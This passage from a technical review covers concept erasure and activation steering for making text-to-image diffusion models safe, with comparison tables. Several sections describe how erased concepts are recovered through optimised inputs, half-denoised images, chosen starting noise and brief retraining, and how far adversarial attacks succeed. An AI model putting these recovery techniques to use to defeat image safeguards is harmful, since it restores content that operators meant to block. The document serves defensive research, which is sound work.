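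Part of the weakening may occur simply because all the terms share one text, so each word gets a smaller share of the cross-attention on a list of twenty than on a list of two. That would also pull the combined direction away from any single category, so the measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Choosing one category at each step

The remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), keeps the whole list but uses only one category at a time. At each denoising step, the program computes the direction $g_i$ for every category, and the direction in which the user's prompt is taking the image:

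$$g_p=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$$

It then picks the category whose direction is closest to the prompt's,

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\frac{g_i\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

and runs Safe Latent Diffusion with that category's terms alone. At the next step it chooses again. A version for SAFREE compares the prompt with each category's subspace and projects away only the one that contains most of it.

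Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four sets of prompts. CoProV2 is a harsher successor to the CoPro dataset. The figures are harmful rates in per cent.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
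| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

CASG helps in all eight comparisons and barely changes how well images match ordinary prompts. The gain is largest on T2VSafetyBench, where CASG removes more than half of the harmful images that Safe Latent Diffusion let through. The gain is small on I2P, but 10.2% is already close to the level at which the detectors' false alarms make further progress hard to see.

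Having GPT-4o choose one category per prompt before generation starts works less well. The harmful rate fell to 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, nearly as low as with CASG, but rose to 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than with the full list. Xiang and colleagues blame ambiguous prompts, which GPT-4o can misclassify, and the use of a category chosen at the start, which can't be changed as the image develops.

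In another experiment, on T2VSafetyBench, they replaced the terms on the list with synonyms and changed nothing else. The harmful rate of ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two-thirds of the improvement that CASG had achieved with the original terms. More abstract terms raised the rate slightly, to 26.9%. CASG reduced the rate with every version of the list, but its rate also depended on the wording, ranging from 7.9% with detailed terms to 18.9% with abstract ones. An operator who tried several wordings might gain almost as much as one who installed a more sophisticated method.

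CASG also needs a separate prediction for each category, so the number of predictions grows with the list. With seven categories, it needs nine predictions per step, while Safe Latent Diffusion needs three.

Cai and colleagues used much the same rule with their prototypes. For I2P, they pooled the prototypes of all seven harms, which would make 112 at 16 each, and applied only the one closest to the prompt. So a long list can work well if the program uses only the entry that fits. Neither method can do much when no entry fits. The prototype method applies no correction, while CASG still picks the nearest category, and the results for sexual prompts show that a wrong category can have little effect.

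### Adding entries as new harms appear

If nobody can write a complete list in advance, the list has to grow while the service is running. TIDIER includes a component that finds candidates by flagging prompts and images that a separate classifier judges harmful but that aren't close to any single concept on the list or, on average, to the nearest few. The program groups similar flagged cases and proposes a group as a new entry once it looks stable. A person reviews every proposal.

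Kaippilly Mana and colleagues tested this by removing concepts from the list and sending prompts about the removed concepts. The component flagged 79% of those prompts, compared with 6% of harmful prompts whose concepts were still on the list and 3% of safe prompts. With half the entries removed, the component raised the F1 score for implied hatred from 0.58 to 0.67, recovering about two-fifths of the loss.

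The missing concepts in this test were all forms of hatred, like the rest of the list, so the test shows that the component can find new targets of a familiar harm. Finding an unfamiliar harm depends on the separate classifier, because a case that the classifier misses never reaches a reviewer.

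## Is an erased concept really gone?

A concept can be on the list, and the edited model can refuse to draw it on request, and it may still be in the model. The edit may have destroyed the model's ability to depict the concept, or it may only have blocked the usual route from words to image. Ordinary tests can't tell these apart. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that an unedited model also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is nonsense such as "asdf hjasfk". So a coherent picture with no dog in it doesn't prove that the model has forgotten dogs. (This Lu is not the one behind MACE.)

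### Removal and avoidance

Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities *destruction-based removal* and *guidance-based avoidance*. Bayes' rule shows where they differ. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$P(x\mid c)\;\propto\;P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

where $P(x)$ is how probable the image is without any prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ is how strongly the model connects that image with the prompt. Removal lowers $P(x)$ for every image that shows the concept. Avoidance changes only the connection, so the images remain as probable as before and the concept's name no longer leads to them. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) draws a similar line between long-term and short-term forgetting.

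Removal and avoidance should lead to different replacements for the erased concept. After removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, so the model should consistently produce the closest image it still can. After avoidance, the prompt doesn't steer the model towards anything in particular, so the replacements should vary.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three painters' styles as the concepts to erase. Three were UCE and the two versions of ESD. The other four were gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the concept; task vectors, which subtract a learned change from the weights; and RECE and STEREO, which look for inputs that still bring the concept back and erase those as well.

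### What resurfaced in the erased models

Lu and colleagues call their tests probes. Some probes used inputs that an optimisation program had found. Others gave the model visual context, either a picture with part masked out or an image that the unedited model had begun to denoise. Another added extra noise during generation. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row instead covers unrelated concepts, for which higher is better.

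| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vectors | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Optimised input (Textual Inversion) | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Optimised input (UnlearnDiffAtk) | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Image begun by the unedited model, 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
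| The same, 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

All seven methods work when tested only with ordinary prompts. But Textual Inversion brought the erased concept back in about two-thirds of the images from UCE and ESD-x, the two methods that edit cross-attention. ESD-u did better but still failed often.

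A method can also pass one test and fail another. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the erased concept from RECE's model only 7.2% of the time, but when the unedited model did the first tenth of the denoising, RECE's model completed the image as the erased concept 36.5% of the time. STEREO withstood that test, but the concept returned 21.2% of the time when the unedited model did the first fifth of the denoising.

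A half-denoised image already reveals part of the concept, since the composition takes shape early. But the models edited with gradient ascent and task vectors also started from half-denoised images, and they seldom produced the concept. Evidently, a model can't complete the concept from those early steps unless it retains some ability to generate it.

The masked pictures are harder to interpret because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part that was never masked, and so recognised the concept between 62% and 69% of the time for every method. CLIP scores for the masked area alone are more informative. They were just over 29 for the unedited model, about 27 for UCE and ESD-x, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u did better than gradient ascent here, which doesn't fit a neat division between methods that avoid a concept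 and methods that remove it.

The test with extra noise used only the ordinary prompt. Lu and colleagues kept the best of several images in this test, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those in the first row. Even so, the extra noise sometimes brought back a church where both kinds of optimised input had failed.

Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model generated in place of the erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to converge on one replacement, as expected if the concept had been removed, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied images. The published version of the study adds that steering generation with a classifier could recover traces of erased concepts, even in models where other probes had failed to do so.

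They conclude that most erasure methods make a model avoid a concept without removing it. The evidence for this is strong for UCE and ESD-x, but there is weaker evidence that gradient ascent and STEREO come close to real removal. Models treated with those two methods drew unrelated concepts recognisably only a little over half the time, compared with 70% to 75% for UCE, ESD and RECE. A model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse, so some of the apparent removal may be general damage.

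None of the thirteen concepts was unsafe, and Lu and colleagues explicitly leave abstract ones such as violence to others.

### Starting noise that still leads to the concept

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can still produce a given picture of an erased concept from some starting noise. The concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. They found such noise for all nine erasure methods they examined, and the reproductions were close to the originals. For single images, they also found at least ten clearly different starting points each.

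The existence of such noise wouldn't mean much if it were wildly unlike the noise that the model normally starts from. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compared three sets: the noise behind pictures of the erased concept ($E$), the noise behind ordinary photographs ($R$), and genuinely random noise ($\mathcal N$). For each set they calculated how improbable its members are, and then took the ratio

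$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{D(E,\mathcal N)}{D(R,\mathcal N)}$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of improbabilities lie. A value near 1 means that pictures of the erased concept start from noise about as ordinary as any other picture's. A large value would suggest successful erasure, and an example they constructed to illustrate success reaches 43. The highest value for any real method was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. Many methods scored about the same as the model before erasure.

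This sounds worse for erasure than it is. For random noise $z$ made up of $n$ numbers, the improbability is

$$-\log p(z)=\frac n2\log 2\pi+\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

This formula depends on the noise only through its length, $\lVert z\rVert$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $n=16{,}384$, so random noise has a length of about 128. Any vector of that length counts as likely, even one that would almost never be drawn by chance. So the measure rules out starting points of unusual length, but it doesn't give the chance that a user will generate the concept by accident.

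Another worry is that the technique could make a model reproduce anything. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested this by cutting a picture of a church into small squares and shuffling them. The erased model reproduced the shuffled picture poorly, which is reassuring. A stricter check would use a model that had never learned about churches, but they don't report one.

Their analysis requires access to the model's weights. *ErasureBench* (2026), which uses everyday categories such as birds and trucks, reports that a similar test brought back the erased concept more than half the time in nearly every category. With an empty prompt, the concept came back that often in most categories even without access to the weights.

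### Bringing a concept back by retraining

If erasure only suppresses a concept, brief retraining should restore it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then briefly retrained the models in two ways. One reversed the aim of ESD's training, and the other used DreamBooth, a popular tool for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The figures are the percentages of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

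| Erased with | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

On average, reversed training completely undid ESD's erasure. Painters' styles also came back. Liu and Zhang timed the retraining for one object, and each kind took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

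Recovery was uneven, though. After UCE, reversed training restored French horns almost perfectly, but the tench, a freshwater fish, reached only 4.5%, against 68% before erasure. Liu and Zhang interpret the overall results as evidence that the model's knowledge had stayed largely intact. They may well be right, but DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they don't know, so its success can't show that the model remembered anything. The evidence that knowledge had survived erasure would be far stronger if the same model relearned a church much faster than it learned an object it had never seen, but that comparison is missing.

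If a few minutes of training can make a model produce an erased concept, it may make little practical difference to someone who releases an open model whether the model had retained the concept or learned it again from scratch.

### Erasure trained against adversarial inputs

An obvious response to these results is to include the attacks in training. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* with a method called S-GRACE, which repeatedly searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model not to produce it from them. Earlier methods such as AdvUnlearn work the same way, but AdvUnlearn takes nearly twenty hours to erase one concept, while S-GRACE takes four minutes.

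S-GRACE edits only the text encoder. If $T$ is the original encoder and $T_\theta$ the edited one, the erasure stage minimises

$$\big[1+\text{sim}(T(c),T_\theta(v))\big]+\alpha\big[1-\text{sim}(T(v),T_\theta(v))\big]+\beta\,\lVert T(p)-T_\theta(p)\rVert^2$$

averaged over several inputs and prompts.

- $c$ is the concept's name, and $v$ is an input that still produces the concept.
- $p$ is a harmless prompt whose encoding should stay the same.
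- $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

The first term pushes the encoding of $v$ away from the concept, while the second keeps it fairly close to where it was, so that it moves to something related. When Yin and colleagues left out either the second or third term, the attack they used never succeeded, but the CLIP score fell from 29.4 to about 16 and the model no longer produced coherent images.

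The next table gives harmful rates, or recognition rates for the church and Van Gogh, averaged over ordinary prompts and three kinds of attack (two for illegal activity). R.A.C.E. is an earlier method that also trains against attacks.

| Concept | No erasure | ESD | R.A.C.E. | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 92.0 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Church | 95.0 | 43.0 | 18.5 | 2.0 |
| Nudity | 98.1 | 48.8 | 30.2 | 8.8 |
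| Violence | 85.4 | 69.5 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Illegal activity | 76.9 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training clearly helps, but it helps least with the broadest concepts. For illegal activity, S-GRACE's rate was 12.2% on ordinary prompts, but 66.3% and 73.5% under the two attacks. Yin and colleagues found that the inputs from their search for violence and illegal activity kept drifting away from those concepts, so the method was erasing things that weren't quite the target. Cai and colleagues used prototypes to address the same difficulty with broad concepts.

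Robustness to one attack doesn't reliably carry over to another. Yin and colleagues tested S-GRACE against another nudity attack, which it hadn't been trained to resist, and the attack succeeded 59.9% of the time. The same attack succeeded 57.8% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 71.1% against R.A.C.E., but only 5.6% against STEREO, which uses it in training. Defenders therefore rely on a list of attacks as well as a list of concepts, and both lists have gaps.

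S-GRACE's results, however good, don't show that a concept has been removed. The method changes only the encoder that processes the prompt and leaves the network that generates the images unchanged, so by design it only blocks access to the concept. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that robust methods more generally stop adversarial text, but that a test that bypasses the text still detects the concept's visual features in the model. It proposes using the signal from that test during erasure. VisualErase, by Xiang and colleagues, also tries to act on the images themselves, and does so without training on attacks.

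### Subtracting a concept from the weights

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argued in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that the problem is tying erasure to particular words. They found that ESD protects against a small range of inputs close to the concept's name but leaves those further away largely unaffected.

Their alternative begins by making the model worse. They train a copy of it to produce the concept, using pictures with empty captions so that no prompt is involved. The change in the weights is the *task vector*, $\tau$, and subtracting it from the original weights should have the opposite effect:

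$$\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta=\theta_0-\alpha\tau$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ the copy's weights, and $\alpha$ the strength of the erasure. Someone still has to choose the concept, but they define it with pictures, and the edit uses no text.

To check that this works for all inputs, one would have to try them all, which is impossible for Stable Diffusion. Pham and colleagues did something close to it on a toy model that draws handwritten digits and takes eight numbers as its "prompt". With $L$ possible values for each number there are $L^8$ prompts, or 390,625 for $L=5$. They defined safety by the coarsest grid that contains a successful prompt:

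$$L^*=\min\Big\{L:\max_{p\in D_L}P\big(G(p)\in U\big)>\varepsilon\Big\}$$

where $D_L$ is the set of prompts on the grid, $G(p)$ is the image from prompt $p$, $U$ is the set of forbidden images, here zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability. When they erased the zero by ordinary retraining on its label, some prompt at $L=5$ still produced a zero with very high probability. With the task vector, the worst prompt did much less well on every grid they tried.

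The idea also worked on Stable Diffusion, at least against adversarial text prompts. Such prompts for Van Gogh got past seven other erasure methods but not the task vector. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a large $\alpha$, which can harm other concepts.

Lu and colleagues later found that task vectors withstood optimised inputs and half-denoised images, as the first table shows. But when they masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the model filled it in recognisably. Erasure that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording can still leave a concept recoverable from an image. Task vectors also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which were recognised 60.4% of the time, about 10 to 15 points below UCE, ESD and RECE.

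ConceptPrune, which removes neurons, shows a similar trade-off. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compared methods on nudity and found ConceptPrune the most robust against adversarial prompts. But in Zhang and colleagues' test of erased objects, it did the most damage to other classes. Nobody has yet shown a method that passes every probe without much damage to the rest of the model.

### Incomplete erasure and unlisted harms

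Every failure in these experiments involves a concept that somebody had named or illustrated. When an unusual input brings nudity back, a longer or better list wouldn't have prevented it, because nudity was already listed. Conversely, a method could remove nudity so thoroughly that no probe detects it, and the model would still draw gore if nobody had listed gore. UCE's 71.2% therefore doesn't support a steering method that works without a list. Such a method needs its own evidence on harms that nobody specified.

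Steering does not remove an unsafe concept either. The model remains fully able to depict it, and the protection lasts only while steering is switched on.

Even if a listed concept is completely removed, the model might still be able to produce it. Pham and colleagues argue that a model that behaves as if it had never seen an unsafe example could still make unsafe images if it understood negation and what "safe for work" means. Friedrich and colleagues' experiments with filtered training data suggest the same.

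## How does steering work, and can it do without a list?

Safe Latent Diffusion steers images away from a written list of harms. Researchers can also find a direction that leads away from harm by running the model on safe and unsafe inputs and calculating the difference between its internal activations. Whether this makes a list unnecessary depends largely on where the inputs come from.

### The simplest steering vector

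Each layer of a network turns its input into a new set of numbers, called *activations*. Activation Addition (ActAdd), a technique from research on language models, records one layer's activations for some safe inputs and some unsafe ones, and averages each set. The difference between the averages is the *steering vector*, $v$. During generation, the program adds it to the layer's activations, $z$:

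$$v=\mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{unsafe}},\qquad z'=z+\alpha v$$

Here the $\mu$s are the two averages and $\alpha$ is the strength. Suppose activations average $(1,2)$ on safe inputs and $(4,2)$ on unsafe ones, so $v=(-3,0)$. At $\alpha=1$, an unsafe activation of $(4,3)$ moves to $(1,3)$, close to the safe average. But a harmless activation of $(1,1)$ also moves, to $(-2,1)$, far from both averages. The later layers may never have received such values in training, so the picture can come out distorted.

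Most of the newer methods are meant to prevent this damage, either by applying the vector only where it is needed or by using a better vector.

### CASteer

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers. It computes a separate set of vectors for each named concept. For nudity, it combines 15 subjects with 14 settings, such as "on a beach", to make 210 prompts, and pairs each prompt with a copy that adds the word "nudity".

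The model generates an image from both prompts in a pair, starting from the same noise, while the program saves the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. It averages these outputs over the image and over all the pairs, subtracts the harmless average from the other, and scales the result to length 1. This gives one vector, $s$, for each layer and step. It points towards the concept, so the program subtracts it:

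$$c'=c-\beta\,\max\big(\langle s,c\rangle,\,0\big)\,s$$

Here $c$ is the layer's output at one patch of the image, and the product $\langle s,c\rangle$ measures how much of the concept that patch contains. Steering leaves a patch unchanged if it contains none of the concept, so it can alter a figure on a beach without altering the beach.

If the concept lies along $s=(1,0)$, the vector $(0.8,0.6)$ from the earlier examples has a dot product of 0.8 with $s$. With strength $\beta=1$, the output becomes $(0,0.6)$, the same result as with UCE and SAFREE. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta=2$, which gives $(-0.8,0.6)$. This mirror image has the same length as the original vector, so the layer's output doesn't get weaker overall.

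The maximum in the formula matters because of this mirroring. Without the maximum, a patch at $(-0.8,0.6)$, which points away from the concept, would flip to $(0.8,0.6)$ and point towards it. In practice, the maximum made little difference. On I2P prompts, NudeNet counted 646 exposed body parts in images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. CASteer reduced the count to 12 without the maximum and 7 with it. The CLIP score for ordinary images fell only slightly, from 31.3 to 31.1.

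The advantage of leaving out the maximum is that the formula then amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix, $I-\beta ss^{\top}$, which the program can merge into the layer's own weights on newer models such as SDXL. CASteer then becomes a form of concept erasure, although it still defines nudity the same way.

Because the vectors come from inside the network, they also work on wordings that nobody listed. Gaintseva and colleagues removed Mickey Mouse and then used prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland". In 156 of 185 comparisons, people found less of Mickey in CASteer's image than in one from SPM, an erasure method, and they preferred SPM's image in only four. Theory offers some support for this result. For small changes, editing the cross-attention outputs directly can produce any shift in them that editing the encoded prompt can, and usually others as well. But this applies to the best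 possible method of each kind, and CASteer uses only one direction per layer and step.

Steering this way still requires naming the concept. To cover all of I2P, the researchers made vectors for each of its seven categories and averaged them. The share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 25.6%, slightly lower than the 27.0% of the best competing method. In the sexual content category, the share fell from 60.2% to 20.7%, but in the hate category it fell only from 44.2% to 29.0%, and Safe Latent Diffusion did better, at 22.5%.

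### What averaging does to different harms

Averaging the directions for a list of harms gives one general "unsafe" direction, but this average can be weak against every harm because the individual directions can partly cancel. They did so in the long safety lists that Xiang and colleagues tested.

Take two harms. The direction that leads away from the first is $(1,0)$, and the direction that leads away from the second is $(-0.8,0.6)$. Their average is

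$$\frac{(1,0)+(-0.8,\,0.6)}{2}=(0.1,\,0.3)$$

The push against the first harm is the dot product of this average with $(1,0)$, which is 0.1. The push against the second is $-0.8\times0.1+0.6\times0.3$, which is also 0.1. The average therefore pushes against each harm a tenth as strongly as that harm's own vector would.

Increasing the strength doesn't really solve this. Multiplying the average by ten gives $(1,3)$, which restores the full push against both harms. But only the 1 is useful against the first harm, and the 3 moves the image far in a direction unrelated to that harm.

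The average of two directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ keeps a share of $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ of each. It keeps half of each harm when two harms are at right angles, and only a seventh of each when seven harms are all at right angles to one another. The I2P results suggest that real harms overlap more than that, since the averaged vector still removed a good deal of each. But Gaintseva and colleagues warn that averaging may work badly for concepts with little in common.

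The alternative is to keep the vectors separate, which avoids the weak average but again requires a list with one entry per concept. The program removes from each vector whatever overlaps with the ones before it, then applies them one after another. CASteer left 15 exposed body parts on I2P when removing both Snoopy and nudity, compared with 7 when removing nudity alone.

### RASteer

A vector for one concept can also contain parts of other concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues generated images from the vector for "hat" alone, every picture showed a girl or woman in a hat. They had made the vector from pairs such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the concept "girl" should have cancelled out, but evidently it didn't cancel completely.

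In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used CASteer to remove the video-game character Sonic, and images of Snoopy changed to show an ordinary dog. CASteer's check for Sonic flagged 65% of the activations from Snoopy and missed 21% of those from Sonic.

Their remedy, published in October 2026, takes a second list, this time of concepts to keep. The program computes a steering vector for each of these and finds perpendicular directions $u_i$ that span them all. It then measures how much of the target's vector $s$ lies among them, and removes part of that overlap:

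$$o=\sum_i\langle u_i,s\rangle^2,\qquad d\;\propto\;s-(1-o)\sum_i\langle u_i,s\rangle\,u_i$$

The result, $d$, is scaled to length 1 and replaces $s$ in CASteer's formula. If $s=(0.8,0.6)$ and the concept to keep lies along $(0,1)$, the overlap $o$ is 0.36. The program removes 64% of the second number in $s$, which leaves $(0.8,0.216)$, or about $(0.97,0.26)$ after scaling.

Removing the whole overlap would give $(1,0)$ and protect the other concept completely. But when Wu and colleagues tried this, Snoopy stayed recognisable when they tried to erase him. A cartoon dog shares a lot with other cartoon characters, so a vector without the shared part may no longer describe him well. The formula therefore removes a smaller share when the overlap is large.

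For nudity, the concepts to keep were person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench. On I2P prompts, RASteer cut the number of exposed body parts from 612 to 13, compared with 24 for CASteer and 83 for RECE, a method that edits the weights. With RASteer, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.95, against 30.96 for the unedited model.

Both papers counted body parts on I2P with NudeNet, so their figures for the same methods ought to be similar. Mostly they are:

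| Method | Gaintseva and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 612 |
| UCE | 182 | 130 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 113 |
| MACE | 109 | 100 |
| RECE | 66 | 83 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 372 |
| CASteer | 7 | 24 |
| RASteer | – | 13 |

The exception is SAeUron, which suppresses features inside the network that a small additional network has learned to identify. It is nearly the best method in one column and the worst of the protected models in the other. Wu and colleagues ran every rival with its default settings, so SAeUron may need careful tuning.

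RASteer's lead over CASteer is also less certain than its lead over RECE. A difference of 11 body parts across thousands of prompts could be partly luck, and the strength setting, $\beta$, matters about as much as the choice of method. In tests by Wu and colleagues, RASteer's count was 13 with $\beta = 2$, 4 with $\beta = 3$, and 16 with $\beta = 4$. The totals also include feet, bellies and armpits, which made up more than half of the detections before steering. Detections of genitalia fell from 24 to 6 with RASteer and to 9 with CASteer.

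The evidence on characters is stronger. With Snoopy as the target, an image classifier recognised him in 10.8% of RASteer's images, against 25.4% when Wu and colleagues switched off the correction that protects other concepts. With the correction on, pictures of Mickey also stayed much closer to the originals, with an FID of 82 instead of 171. The correction makes removal more effective because a vector with less irrelevant content is also better at finding the patches that contain the target.

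### Contrastive pairs in place of names

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (March 2026) define harm by examples. They built SafeSteerDataset, which has 2,300 contrastive pairs of prompts, to train their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT).

The dataset starts from six categories: sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content. The researchers divided these into 23 subcategories. Violence, for example, covers physical harm, abuse, bloody content, self-harm and torture. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ten situations for each subcategory and ten pairs of safe and unsafe prompts for each situation. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow, and the unsafe one adds a swastika in the web's centre. A second model then compared the meanings of the two prompts in each pair. The researchers set a minimum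 similarity of 0.7 because CAT would learn any other differences between the prompts along with the harm.

Some of the unsafe prompts are questionable. Those under "embarrassment" include someone who has forgotten an anniversary and someone who walks into a glass door while looking at a phone. Few people would want an image generator to suppress either. CAT has no mechanism for discounting weak examples, so it learns to steer away from these too.

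#### The map and the gate

CAT replaces the fixed steering vector with a function, $T$, that works out a different shift for each activation. At each steered layer, the program averages the activations over all positions to get $\bar z$, and changes every position $z$ by the same amount:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z)-\bar z\big)$$

The gate, $C$, is 1 if the activation looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, nothing changes. The function $T$ is a small neural network with one hidden layer, whose output the program adds to its input:

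$$T(z)=z+\text{MLP}(z)$$

Training starts with the network's output at zero, so at first $T$ changes nothing. It then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert z_s-T(z_u)\rVert+\lambda\,\lVert z_s-T(z_s)\rVert$$

where $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the activations from the unsafe and safe prompts of a pair. The first term moves each unsafe activation towards that of its safe twin. The second penalises any change to an activation that is already safe.

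Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a toy problem to show why the shift should vary. Four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square. Two opposite clusters have to move inwards and the other two outwards. ActAdd applies one vector to all four, so it averages the required movements into a direction that suits none of them. The small network moves each cluster to its own target without using cluster labels.

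They tried three kinds of gate. The simplest, from earlier work, draws a box around the unsafe activations in the training data and opens for anything inside it. Another uses a linear boundary between the safe and unsafe averages. The third draws an ellipsoid around the unsafe examples:

$$C(z)=1\quad\text{if}\quad(z-\mu_u)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_u^{-1}\,(z-\mu_u)\le\eta$$

Here $\mu_u$ is the average unsafe activation, $\hat\Sigma_u$ describes how the unsafe activations spread in different directions, and the threshold $\eta$ is set to include, say, 95% of them. An ellipsoid can follow the shape of the examples more closely than a box. Estimating that shape is difficult because an activation can have over a thousand numbers, and there are too few examples to determine all the relationships between those numbers. The method therefore uses a standard correction to keep the estimate stable.

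#### Results on Z-Image and Infinity

They tested CAT on two recent models, Z-Image and Infinity. Z-Image is a diffusion transformer. Infinity predicts an image piece by piece, somewhat as a language model predicts text, so it isn't a diffusion model. They trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the rest, which contained 230 unsafe prompts. They rated the images with ShieldGemma, an automatic safety classifier.

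The table shows the best setting for each method. Linear-ACT scales and shifts each number in an activation separately, while the affine map allows any linear change. The CLIP scores come from ordinary captions, and a score of 0.33 here corresponds to 33 in the other tables.

| Method | Z-Image: harmful rate (%) | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: harmful rate (%) | Infinity: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
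| None | 33.91 | 0.35 | 31.74 | 0.33 |
| ActAdd | 9.57 | 0.34 | 12.17 | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.61 | 0.22 | 2.61 | 0.16 |
| Affine map | 8.70 | 0.25 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| CAT | 6.96 | 0.33 | 4.78 | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT has the lowest harmful rates on both models, but its CLIP scores show that it ruins the images. Without a gate, it reduced Infinity's harmful rate to zero, but with a CLIP score of 0.07, which means the images were close to noise. CAT is the only method in the table with a harmful rate below 9% and a normal CLIP score on either model.

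It is less clear how much of this success comes from the more complex map. On Z-Image, the rates work out to 22 harmful images for ActAdd and 16 for CAT, a difference that could easily be chance. On Infinity, the counts are 28 and 11, which is better evidence that the map helps. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also ran the test on sexual content alone, to see whether a linear method is enough for a single harm. On Z-Image, the rates were 7.3% for ActAdd and 4.7% for CAT. These percentages fit a test of about 41 prompts, in which case the methods differ by one image.

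The best results did not use the ellipsoid gate. Z-Image did best with no gate, and Infinity did best with the older box. With the ellipsoid, Z-Image's harmful rate was 34.78%, no lower than without steering, so the gate probably almost never opened. The second term of the loss seems to serve the same purpose as the gate, since it trains the map itself to leave safe activations unchanged.

CAT's results also depend on which part of the model it steers. The main results come from steering the second half of the layers in both the text encoder and the image network, because changing the early layers wrecked the images. On Infinity, steering only one of the two did almost nothing. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone protected better than steering both, bringing the harmful rate down to 2.17% with a CLIP score of 0.32.

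CAT averages each activation over all positions, so it can miss a harmful detail in a small part of the picture, as its developers acknowledge. CASteer checks each patch separately and should be better at catching such details, but it has to be given the name of each concept to look for.

CAT's loss contains no category labels, and the program pools all the pairs. The researchers used the categories only to decide which pairs to generate. However, the test prompts come from the same 23 subcategories as the training prompts, so the results don't show what happens with harms outside them. Xue and colleagues set out to test that with their method, SafeDIG.

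### Steering away from a pile of unsafe images

CAT requires a safe counterpart for every unsafe prompt. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses only unsafe images and requires no training.

Their method starts from another way of looking at denoising. A prediction of the noise in $x_t$ is also a prediction of the clean image underneath. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and an ideal network predicts their average, $E_{\text{data}}$. Some of those images are safe and others are not. If $w$ is the probability that $x_t$ came from an unsafe image, then

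$$E_{\text{data}}=(1-w)\,E_{\text{safe}}+w\,E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives

$$E_{\text{safe}}=E_{\text{data}}+\beta^*\big(E_{\text{data}}-E_{\text{unsafe}}\big),\qquad \beta^*=\frac{w}{1-w}$$
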